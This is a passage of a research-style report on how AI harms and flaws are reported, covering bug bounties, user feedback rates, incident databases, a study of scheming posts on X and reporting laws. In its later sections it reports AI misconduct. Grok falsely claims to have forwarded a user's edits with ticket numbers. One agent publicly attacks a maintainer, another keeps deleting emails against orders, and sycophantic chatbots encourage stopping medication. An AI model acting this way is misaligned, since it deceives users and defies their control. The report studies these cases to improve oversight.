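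OpenAI's security bounty has the longest record. Fortune (2023) counted 14 flaws the day after the company announced the program. The total had reached 209 when OpenAI raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (eWeek, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*). A year later it was 409 (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*), so the third year brought almost as many rewarded flaws as the first two combined.

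The larger top reward may have attracted more researchers, but OpenAI also had more products for them to attack. Typical payments are far below the maximum. They averaged $1,287.50 at the launch and about $591 over three months in early 2026, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. The payments are mostly for security flaws rather than problems with how a model behaves.

For problems with AI behaviour, the numbers are much lower. DIGIT counted two rewards in the first few days of OpenAI's safety bounty, and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* later counted six. The post gives three possible explanations: OpenAI's systems may already be robust, too few people may know about the bounty, or the company may interpret its rules narrowly to save money. Its author thinks the first is the most likely. Any of the three would result in few rewards, but the number of submissions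 would help distinguish between them. Six rewards from ten reports would suggest that few people know of the bounty or find anything, while six from 2,000 would suggest that researchers and OpenAI disagree about what qualifies.

Google also pays far more for reports of conventional flaws than for AI ones. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives total rewards of more than $17 million for the year across all its products. Only $890,000 of this, or about 5%, was for AI vulnerabilities, according to heise online's news report *Google*. The Tokyo event accounted for $400,000, an average of roughly $5,700 per valid report. Google's rules exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations, so the payments do not reflect how often researchers find either.

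Public events can draw more people than a private bounty. Zhu and colleagues tested their ideas about flaw reporting with hundreds of people at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention, where participants attacked AI systems to find weaknesses. Because everyone at such an event sees the reporting form, it can show whether people can use the form but not whether they would have found it on their own.

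### Why participants are not typical

None of these figures is a reporting rate. Bounty participants set out to find a particular kind of flaw, usually for money, and the organiser has told them where to send it. A biologist who gets an alarming answer while preparing a lecture was not looking for a flaw, has not been told where to report one, and may never have heard of the bounty.

Selection also excludes people who might have had something to report. Anthropic turned away about half of its 800 applicants. Others never apply because they object to the confidentiality terms, and some prefer to post their jailbreaks on social media, where they get credit immediately. A person who found a serious flaw and published it on X would not appear in any of the tables above.

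The number of flaws is also unknown. If 50 researchers independently find the same jailbreak and one reports it, 100% of the problems have been reported, but by only 2% of the people who found them. Bounties tend to encourage this, since a company that pays only for new findings gives researchers no reason to report a flaw that someone else has already reported.

Bounty organisers could calculate how often their own participants report the flaws they find. Anthropic kept usage logs during its private bounty and used them to estimate working hours. It could also have used them to count the participants who obtained a qualifying answer but never submitted it. The resulting rate would apply only to paid, experienced testers, and would probably be an upper limit for everyone else.

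### Too many poor reports

AI has made it easy to write a report that looks professional but describes a flaw that does not exist. Someone still has to check it, and on a small software project that person may be a volunteer. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, announced that the project would stop paying bounties. He wanted to remove the incentive to send poorly researched reports, many of them generated with AI.

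Ending the payments removes a reason to spend days looking for flaws, though it doesn't stop anyone from reporting a real one. Other organisations have changed their rules less drastically. Piao and colleagues found two AI vendors whose policies address automated testing or AI-written reports, for instance by requiring researchers to disclose that they used AI. A disclosure rule helps staff decide which reports to check first, but it relies on the honesty of people who may be sending dozens of reports in the hope of being paid for one.

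Inviting only selected researchers also keeps the number of reports down. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the bounty was invite-only so that the company could give timely feedback on submissions. This benefits the researchers who are invited, especially compared with the automated reply that Barton-Cooper received from xAI. But it excludes capable newcomers with no track record and anyone who finds a dangerous jailbreak by accident. Unless the flaw fits one of the few open programmes, they have only the same feedback buttons and contact forms as every other user.

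## Do ordinary users tell the company when a chatbot goes wrong?

Most chatbot conversations seem to end without the user rating an answer or reporting a problem. Google's developers rated about 0.6% of their exchanges with an internal coding assistant in 2025, while users of a public Meta chatbot left a rating in 19% of conversations in 2022. Neither figure measures the share of serious failures that users report, because most ratings concern ordinary quality. Users also like some harmful answers, so a company that relies on ratings may count those answers as successes.

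### What a rating, a report and a conversation reveal

A chatbot might wrongly tell a user that two medicines are safe to take together. If the user presses the thumbs-down button under the answer, they are giving explicit feedback, which is a rating or report that a user deliberately submits. The company can see which answer the user disliked, but it can't tell from the click alone whether the problem was a wrong answer or one that was too long.

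Some interfaces ask users to explain their rating. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how ChatGPT did this. In May 2023, clicking either thumb opened a text box with a few checkboxes. A year later, a thumbs-down led to a list of categories. A category can show whether an answer was dangerous or dull. A written report can also include what happened outside the chat, for instance that the user took two medicines together and fell ill.

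ChatGPT users could not change a rating after submitting it. If someone gave an answer a thumbs-up and a pharmacist told them the next day that it was wrong, they could not withdraw the rating.

The company can also look for implicit feedback, such as signs of dissatisfaction in what users write or do next. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts implicit feedback into praise and four negative kinds: rephrasing the request, pointing out that an answer is wrong, correcting it, and asking for something it left out. For example, a user gives implicit feedback by replying that the leaflet warns against combining the medicines.

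Signs of dissatisfaction in users' messages are common but ambiguous. Someone who asks for labels on a chart may be annoyed that they are missing, or may have only just thought of them. Silence is even harder to interpret. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, and explains that satisfied users often just leave. But users who have given up also leave, as do those who believe a wrong answer about medicines.

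### How often Google's developers used the buttons

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured both kinds of feedback in Cider Chat, an assistant built into the software Google's programmers use to write code. More than 10,000 people used it between 10 March and 11 May 2025. The researchers randomly selected 372 of those who had made more than ten requests, a cutoff meant to exclude people who were just trying it.

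Over the nine weeks, these 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant, with about 36,000 turns (messages from the user) in total. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). Those 200 include the thumbs-up, so complaints were rarer still. Nam and colleagues attribute the low numbers to developers' reluctance to interrupt their work, which is plausible, but the logs don't record developers' reasons.

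The researchers then tried to infer satisfaction from the tone of what developers wrote next:

1. They set aside the first message of each conversation, which has no earlier answer to react to. About 29,900 messages remained, or 83% of the total.
2. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rated the tone of each message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive.
3. Developers often paste in error messages, which the model tended to misread as frustration. For messages with a negative rating, the researchers had a model separate the developer's own words from the pasted text, then rated the developer's words alone.
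4. They converted the ratings to scores from −1 to 1 and averaged them over each conversation.

About 7% of all turns came out negative and 1% positive. Together that is more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating.

To check the method, Nam and colleagues compared its labels with users' thumbs ratings. Only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a non-neutral tone, but on those the two measures agreed more often than expected by chance. Two of the researchers also judged random samples of 50 turns per category by hand. The automatic label matched their judgment for 85% of negative turns, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones.

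The result for turns labeled neutral matters most, because they made up three-quarters of the total. If 25% of them really expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, the method missed about 6,750 such turns, more than twice the roughly 2,900 it found.

Tone is also a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one, so the 7% is not a count of failures. It does seem to measure something real, since negative conversations lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. Developers whose messages were more negative in the early weeks were also slightly less likely to return later (a correlation of 0.15).

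Professional developers may behave quite differently from the public, so the 0.6% could be too high or too low for a consumer chatbot. Developers can often tell an answer is wrong because the code fails to run, while someone who asks about medicines may have no easy way to check. But developers at Google may be able to complain directly to the colleagues who built the tool, which would reduce their use of the buttons. The sample also leaves out occasional users, who may never have noticed the buttons.

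### Rates from other chatbots

The closest comparison is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to American adults in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyses about 228,000 conversations from the chatbot's first three and a half months. In that time, 31% of users rated at least one reply, with roughly as many thumbs-up as thumbs-down.

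These users came to a research demonstration and had agreed to let Meta release their conversations, so they were probably more willing to help than most users. They also had more chances to click, because their conversations averaged about 12 replies, compared with fewer than six at Google. The chatbot was far weaker than current ones, which may have given people more to complain about.

*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset called WildFeedback, in which 38,992 of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback that users typed into the chat. Many of the comments were as brief as "wrong".

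| Tool and users | What counted as feedback | Conversations with feedback | Messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant, 2025 | Thumbs up or down | 2% | 0.6% |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Thumbs up or down | 19% | About 4.5% |
| ChatGPT, in WildFeedback | Written comments on an answer | About 4% | – |

The 4% figure depends heavily on how feedback is defined and which software detects it. Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations from two public collections and, using a broad definition, found feedback in more than half of the messages that users sent later in a conversation. A language model given the same task found only 36% of the feedback they had identified by hand. WildFeedback also relied on automatic detection, so its 4% may be much too low.

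People give far more feedback when someone asks for it. In a trial of an AI tool for genetic analysis, 11 participants submitted 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations, according to *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026). But unlike ordinary chatbot users, they had joined a study in which they were expected to fill in forms.

Users' reports of their own habits are a weak substitute for logs. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of 526 ChatGPT users, 53% of those who had used the thumbs buttons said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Such frequent use is hard to reconcile with feedback rates of 2% of conversations at Google, or even 19% at Meta. The difference is partly because the researchers were looking for people who had given feedback. Respondents may also have overestimated how often they click.

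### How many serious failures would users flag?

None of these rates separates serious failures from ordinary annoyances. If one in 1,000 of the 36,000 turns at Google had contained a serious failure, there would have been 36 such turns. If developers rated failures no more often than other turns, those 36 would have received about 0.2 ratings on average, with a roughly 80% chance of receiving none.

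A large consumer company has much more traffic, so it would instead have trouble finding the serious failures among its ratings. At the same rates, a billion turns would contain a million serious failures, and users would rate about 5,600 of them. But users would submit 5.6 million ratings in total, so staff who read them at random would find, on average, one serious failure per 1,000 ratings.

Users probably flag failures more often than other answers, since a bad answer gives them a reason to click. The BlenderBot data support this. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers vote on the quality of each sampled reply. Extrapolated to all replies, the votes suggest that users gave a thumbs-down to about 5.8% of bad replies and 1.2% of good ones. If failures at Google were also nearly five times as likely as other answers to be rated, the 36 failures would have produced about one rating.

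However, most of BlenderBot's bad replies were nonsensical, off topic or unrelated to what the user had just said, and anyone can see these faults. Users might flag a dangerous answer less often if it sounds sensible. Crowdworkers considered 1.1% of the replies inappropriate, the category closest to a safety problem, but users flagged only 0.1% as inappropriate. Crowdworkers judged nearly half of those flagged replies to be good.

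A company could directly measure how often users flag serious failures. It would draw conversations at random, rated or not, and have reviewers mark the failures before checking which ones users had flagged. At one failure per 1,000 turns, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 turns to find 300. Software could narrow the search, as long as reviewers also checked a sample of the turns it did not select. The company would then need to ask some of the affected users whether they had noticed anything wrong, because people who saw no problem had nothing to report.

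### Why users give little feedback

Some people don't know that they can give feedback. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 78 respondents who had used none of ChatGPT's feedback tools explained why. The most common reason, given by 27 of them (34.6%), was that they were unaware of the option. This is only weak evidence of how many ChatGPT users are unaware, because the respondents were mostly young and were recruited through social media, AI forums and the survey website Prolific in May 2023, when ChatGPT was six months old.

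Respondents who knew about the tools found them easy to use, but only 29% of all respondents had written a comment. Commenters mainly wanted to contribute to AI's development, comment on their own use of the tool, and report technical faults rather than harm. Concern about social or ethical problems was the least common motive, apart from a few one-off answers. Only 11% of commenters had heard back from OpenAI.

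For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what happens when a conversation with a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, mostly used chatbots for simple questions. Four of these had not known they could give the chatbot feedback, and tended to abandon the conversation instead.

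From the experienced users' accounts the researchers identified four barriers. Each involves both the chatbot and the user:

| Barrier | What the chatbot does | How the user responds |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Loses track of the goal | Starts a new chat or does the task alone |
| Verifiability | Makes things up or gives no evidence | Skips the checking, especially when short of time |
| Communication | Apologises or guesses but doesn't ask what the user meant | Senses a problem but can't put it into words |
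| Informativeness | Leaves things out or changes too much | Types something like "try again" |

The verifiability barrier is probably the most serious obstacle to reporting harm, since a user who never checks an answer can't report that it was false. The communication barrier affects people who notice a problem but find it difficult to explain, as they must in a written report.

The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, which looks like ChatGPT but has extra tools. Users can highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a change, compare two versions side by side, or ask the model to explain how it interpreted their feedback. They can also open a panel where the model asks questions to help turn a vague complaint into a clear instruction. Twenty volunteers used ChatGPT and FeedbackGPT, in random order, for at least 20 minutes each on a writing task.

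| Users' feedback to the chatbot | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Was clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length | 242 characters | 585 characters |

All the differences except the one in clarity were statistically significant. The volunteers also found it easier to give feedback in FeedbackGPT, but it took more effort. Nine of the 20 felt the burden of getting the feedback right was still on them. The volunteers rated the finished text about the same with both systems.

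The experiment shows that a better interface can draw more useful comments from people who are already trying to improve a text. It does not show whether more people would report a harmful answer, because the comments went to the model to improve the next draft, not to anyone who could fix the underlying flaw. An interface that draws longer comments also does not necessarily draw more of them. The researchers labelled the failures in every reply, so the same data could show what share of failed replies drew a comment under each interface, which would be much closer to a reporting rate.

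### When users like a bad answer

The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows that user ratings can mislead even when they are plentiful. According to OpenAI, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were among the measures of users' approval in the small trial before the launch. They had also helped to train the update as an additional reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to increase. OpenAI said it believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

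In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A flattering answer is pleasant to read and may well earn a thumbs-up. The damage may come later, when the user acts on the answer, or be visible only to someone who compares many conversations.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how users publicly posted examples of ChatGPT encouraging people to stop taking their medication and endorsing conspiracy theories. Others tried to provoke absurd or dangerous answers and shared the results. Enough people posted about the same problem for OpenAI to notice and act.

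The ratings and the complaints could both have been sincere. Someone may enjoy a chatbot's compliments and still be alarmed to see it praise a stranger's decision to give up a medicine. The ratings also had some value, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the model's memory.

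Later evidence from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, suggests the problem extends beyond one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one conversation in 1,000 for the most common type. But among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

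Some of these users may not have been harmed by the risk, and may simply have got the help they wanted. In about 50 cases, however, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement, and many had acted on them, for example by ending a relationship. Most still held the belief, so they had no reason to complain. In another 50 or so, users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and often regretted it afterwards. A rating given when Claude produced the draft would not reflect that regret.

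Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised a model because it had answered a request it should have refused, or because they wanted it to go further. A company that trained its model to produce more of what users praised could therefore weaken its safeguards.

### Adding up individual reports

A company that relies on viral posts could miss a problem such as a chatbot giving bad advice to people with a rare disease, which would affect far fewer users than sycophancy did and wouldn't make for funny screenshots. Dai and colleagues contrast the sycophancy case with Reddit threads from about the same time, in which people described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. The threads led to articles in national magazines, but OpenAI did not respond as quickly. They suggest this was partly because likes and reposts on X had shown the scale of the sycophancy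 problem, while Reddit threads and magazine articles told individual stories. The delusions were probably also harder to fix, since OpenAI could not just restore the previous version.

Dai and colleagues propose a more deliberate method, which they call aggregated individual reporting. It has three parts:

1. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it. They may be users, but also relatives, patients or loan applicants.
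2. An administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns.
3. If a pattern meets a certain condition, the administrator acts on it, for instance by investigating, withdrawing an update or telling the press.

Suppose users normally report 20 dangerous medical answers a week, and then report 100 in the week after an update. Even if people report only 1% of such answers, a fivefold rise is a good reason to investigate. A low reporting rate matters less for detecting a rise than for estimating how many dangerous answers there are, provided the rate stays about the same. But a news story about the update could prompt more people to report even if the chatbot had not become worse.

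Reporting rates can also differ between groups. If older users report half as often as younger ones, a problem that affects both equally will look half as common among older users. Dai and colleagues discuss a method for detecting discrimination that deals with this by assuming a limit on how much the rates can vary. The administrator could also check some cases independently to find out who is not reporting.

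Two American systems show why the second and third parts matter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes customers' complaints to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond. Researchers have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, by contrast, exists to find unusually frequent side effects. Doctors had noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the system's reports helped show that the added risk was mainly to younger men.

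A chatbot's maker would be the best-informed organization to run a reporting system, since it knows when it changed the model. It can also reverse the change, but it could ignore the findings or keep them secret. An outside body, such as a charity or regulator, could publish the findings but would know little beyond what people reported, and charities' projects often end when their funding does. A hospital or other business customer falls between the two. Dai and some of the same colleagues have studied one hospital system that collects clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, and early results pointed to types of error that could affect patients' safety.

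Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use, so it is uncertain how well one would work. People could flood it with false reports to damage a company, much as organised groups leave bad reviews for films they haven't seen. Like the feedback button, it could also fail because people have never heard of it or find the form too much trouble. It would also depend on people recognising that something had gone wrong, so it would do little for users who are happy to have been misled, unless a relative or friend reported the problem for them.

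## Who submits to AI incident databases, and what do the databases miss?

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, but a few regular contributors, including its own editors, have supplied much of its content. The OECD's monitor is about ten times larger because it uses software to collect incidents from the news. Both depend on published accounts, so they miss many harms that happen in private, build up slowly or affect people whom journalists seldom write about. California and the EU now require some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but companies can report only the incidents they notice.

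### How the databases find and count incidents

The AI Incident Database builds its entries from published reports, most of them news articles. Anyone can submit a report through a web form. An editor reviews it and either opens a new incident or adds the report to an existing one. The database advises contributors to record a harm if someone can make a "plausible argument" that it occurred (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). An entry is therefore an allegation that may not have been investigated.

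AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, submitted an incident to each database to see how the process worked and found the two processes much alike. However, AIAAIC has a wider scope and lists controversies that some definitions of an incident would exclude, such as OpenAI's use of YouTube material to train GPT-4.

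CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found only two organisations collecting reports of AI incidents from the public, presumably these two.

The OECD's monitor works mainly by harvesting news:

1. Event Registry, a commercial service, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.
2. The service groups articles about the same happening into a single event.
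3. Software classifies the harm and the people affected.
4. The monitor takes its headline and summary from the article on the most visited website. Ledford (2025) describes this step in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, which used data from 2024.

Agarwal and Nene wrote that the monitor did not accept public submissions at the time, though that may have changed.

| Database | Main source of cases | Who or what sorts them | Latest total found |
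|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submitted reports, mostly news | Editors | Incident numbers up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Submitted reports, mostly news | Reviewers | 905 incidents on 5 May 2024 |
| OECD monitor | Automated news search | Mostly software | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026 |

The first figure is a serial number from the front page of the AI Incident Database, and it may differ from the number of incidents. The difference can be large. For AIAAIC, Agarwal and Nene list an entry numbered 1449 but counted only 905 incidents. The OECD's total includes hazards, where harm was only plausible. That total is large mostly because software can process far more news than volunteers can read, so it is not evidence that the OECD has found ten times as much harm.

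### Who sends in the cases

Agarwal and Nene also counted who had submitted the 657 incidents that were in the AI Incident Database on 5 May 2024.

| Submitter | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Daniel Atherton | 149 |
| Khoa Lam | 93 |
| Ingrid Dickinson, of CSET | 49 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 29 |
| Kate Perkins | 21 |
| AIAAIC | 25 |
| Anonymous submitters | 96 |
| Everyone else | 195 |

Atherton, Lam, Dickinson and Yampolskiy together account for 320 incidents, or 49%. The anonymous submissions could have come from as few as one person or as many as 96. AIAAIC is also on the list, so some of the cases reached one database through the other.

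Richards and colleagues looked at a later version of the database, from 10 March 2025, with 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Most submitters had submitted a single report, while a handful had submitted hundreds. The most prolific were current or former editors of the database. One of them told the researchers informally that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. The number of reports under an incident can therefore depend on how much time one editor had, and is a poor measure of how many people cared about the incident.

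Few of the database's readers contribute to it. Its founder, Sean McGregor, reports more than 400,000 active users for 2025 in *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026). The database grew by roughly 400 incidents between March 2025 and the end of January 2026. Even if a different member of the public had submitted each one, that would be about one submission per 1,000 users. This ratio doesn't measure how often people report the AI problems they encounter, because most users probably come to read about AI failures and have none of their own to report. Some users may also be AI agents, which McGregor suspects caused part of a surge in traffic in late 2025.

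The public therefore rarely uses the database, although anyone can submit to it. Lack of awareness may be one reason, but the database is also poorly suited to personal complaints because it relies on accounts that are already public. The patient whose letter lost the word "null" would have to publish the story, or get it published, before submitting it.

The database also includes reports from sources other than newspapers. Of the five latest reports on its front page in mid-November 2026, four came from the websites of a research institute, a medical association, a Japanese city and a New York medical school. None of the five came from an individual describing what had happened to them, though five reports are too few to establish a trend.

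### How often developers respond

Since 2023 the AI Incident Database has also tried to collect responses from the companies involved. The editors borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where a company's own disclosure often explains a failure better than news reports can. They define a response as an official public statement by an organisation allegedly responsible for the system.

By March 2025, the editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, across 48 of the 962 incidents. Richards and colleagues read them and found that only five met the definition. Many of the rest recorded what other people did. For example, after pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of classmates, the 21 tagged responses covered actions by parents, the school, police and legislators. Others quoted companies' answers to journalists, in which the companies often blamed somebody else. When a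 hospital tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it themselves.

The official responses included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages, and a report by the operator of a security robot that ran into a toddler. The companies promised to learn from the incidents but did not explain what they would change. As far as the researchers could tell, no developer had submitted any of the 163 reports directly.

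The database's five official responses among 962 incidents probably understate how often companies respond, because editors began tagging responses late and may not have searched for a statement on every older case. The low count is stronger evidence that developers do not use the database to explain their failures, which was the purpose of collecting responses.

### Harm to workers

Ledford tested whether a policymaker could use the databases to find out how AI harms workers. The OECD's monitor was easy to search because it tags the groups affected. Ledford selected "workers" in the United States from January 2023 to 1 August 2024 and got 600 incidents, with 6,744 news reports.

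The AI Incident Database had no such filter. Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents, searched the articles for seven terms, including "firing", "scheduling" and "worker death", and read the matches. About 126 incidents matched, and 57 of them concerned harm to workers. A search for "compensation" alone would have returned 33 incidents, 22 of them irrelevant, and missed most of the 57.

The OECD's 600 and Ledford's 57 cover different kinds of cases. The OECD figure includes future threats, which make up 35% of the worker-related cases, while Ledford excluded speculative harms. The OECD's tag also covers people who build AI, such as engineers under pressure to finish a system, whereas Ledford left out disputes inside AI companies.

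News coverage distorts both databases. Worker-related cases in the monitor cluster in arts and entertainment, where 70% of them concern future threats. Hollywood's strikes put those fears on front pages, regardless of how exposed actors and writers were compared with other workers. By contrast, only six incidents in the AI Incident Database matched "scheduling", the search term that turned up software for setting people's shifts. For journalists, a shop assistant who loses hours to a bad algorithm is a much less attractive story than a film star who might lose a role.

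Ledford's study shows that an incident in a database can still be very hard to find for the people who need it. The study cannot show how many cases are missing, because it did not compare the databases with an independent record such as union complaints or tribunal cases.

### Harm to children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or could credibly have done so. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. None included the child's own account of the harm. Each entered the record through someone else, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

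Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation account for 447 cases, a third of the total, and addiction or compulsive use for only 79. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that dependency is the smaller problem. A fake nude image that spreads through a school is a distinct event that parents and police may act on, but a teenager may spend more and more time with a companion chatbot without any single incident marking the harm.

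One of their cases involves a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a relationship of several months with such a chatbot. They point out that there may be no single message in such a conversation that breaks a safety rule. A channel that asks users to flag bad answers is poorly suited to this kind of harm, because the problem lies in the whole relationship.

Other children never use the system that harms them. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into nude images. A report button inside the app would have been available only to the pupils who made the images.

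The researchers did not record where the incidents took place, so they cannot show which countries are missing. Their sources are mainly in English, and the researchers expect children in less-covered regions to be underrepresented. For 112 incidents, the published accounts had too little detail to classify the harm to the individual child.

### Apparent scheming in posts on X

Some people who see an AI system misbehave post a screenshot instead of filling in a form. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, used such posts to look for scheming, which they define as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what its users or developers want. They also included behaviour that was only misaligned or only covert, since either could be an early sign. Their method had four stages:

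1. **Collection.** They searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or shock, and had an image or a link to a shared chat. Posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 yielded 3,391,950 results.
2. **Screening.** A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep doubtful ones. This left 183,420.
3. **Scoring.** A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that scheming or related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. Only 895 posts reached it.
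4. **Removing duplicates.** The researchers merged posts about the same event, partly by software and partly by hand, and ended up with 698 incidents.

Two experts independently rated 52 posts to check Claude's scoring. Claude's scores agreed with the experts' consensus (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other (0.70). This agreement doesn't establish that the screenshots were genuine, because neither Claude nor the experts could always tell.

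Most of the evidence was moderate. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The incident that scored 8 involved an AI agent that published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its proposed change to a widely used piece of software.

In another case, the chatbot Grok told a user over several months that their suggested edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, were in a review queue. It gave ticket numbers, said to expect answers within 48 to 72 hours and described how it was passing the suggestions to human teams. Either these systems did not exist or Grok had no access to them. A user in that position would believe they had reported a problem and wait for a reply, though nobody at the company had received anything.

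The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and general complaints about AI 1.3-fold, so more discussion of AI does not fully explain the rise. Several companies released more capable agents during those months, and people gave these agents more access to files and accounts. More use of agents could produce more incidents even if each agent behaved no worse. Users may also have become better at documenting what they saw.

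X is an unrepresentative source, since many of its users are programmers and AI enthusiasts and few discuss, say, an AI tool in a hospital. Employees often can't post screenshots from work because of confidentiality. The researchers conclude that the true number of such incidents is almost certainly higher than 698, although some of the 698 may be fakes or mistakes. They also can't calculate how often AI systems scheme, because they don't know how many conversations went normally.

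According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of these incidents, though they give no figure. One incident it did include appears to be that of OpenClaw, an agent that kept deleting a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop. This happened in February 2026, and the database added it between May and July. The user was a director of AI alignment at Meta, which made the story unusually attractive to the press. If someone without that job title had posted the same screenshot, the incident might not have been added.

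The people who posted had noticed a problem, attributed it to AI and made it public. It is unknown whether they also told the developer, so the study doesn't give a reporting rate. It suggests that at least some underreporting in the databases happens after people have posted about a problem, because nobody transfers their posts to a place where others can find them.

### Why the totals keep rising

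The AI Incident Database has been adding cases faster. The table uses the incident numbers in three of its quarterly summaries, one from 2025 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*) and two from 2026 (also by Atherton), and the latest number on the database's front page.

| Period | New incident numbers |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
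| May to July 2026 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | At least 210 |

AI may well be causing more harm, since far more people use it and agents can do more damage than chatbots. But the number of incidents in a database also depends on how many failures journalists cover and how much of that coverage contributors submit. If AI use doubled, journalists covered a 25% larger share of the failures, and contributors submitted a 20% larger share of the coverage, the database would grow three times as fast (2 × 1.25 × 1.2), even if AI failed no more often per use.

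Atherton, who edits the database, attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). His summary for May to July 2026 adds another cause, the editors' choice of what to research. Fake videos during Kosovo's election led him to search the country's press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. The same batch includes an earthquake warning system's failure in February 2023, so part of the increase in 2026 consists of old events.

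Comparing incidents with all news about AI is one way to adjust for media interest. The OECD did this in a conference presentation, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), and found that incidents had increased in number but remained a stable share of AI-related events. On the monitor's page, the OECD describes the share as falling. Neither result measures safety, because the share can fall without incidents becoming rarer, for example if companies launch twice as many products and the press covers every launch.

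The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain press attention while others lose it. A theme may drop out of the news because it has become less common or merely less novel, and the monitor's data don't show which.

A better measure would divide the number of incidents by how much AI is used. McGregor says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that people trust aviation because the government collects accident data and knows how safe flying is per mile. AI companies hold the usage figures for their systems, and the databases have to rely on accidents that become public.

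### What companies must report

Governments can get around the dependence on journalists by requiring companies to report incidents themselves. Three laws do this, with different thresholds and deadlines.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January |
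| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Takes effect in January 2027 |
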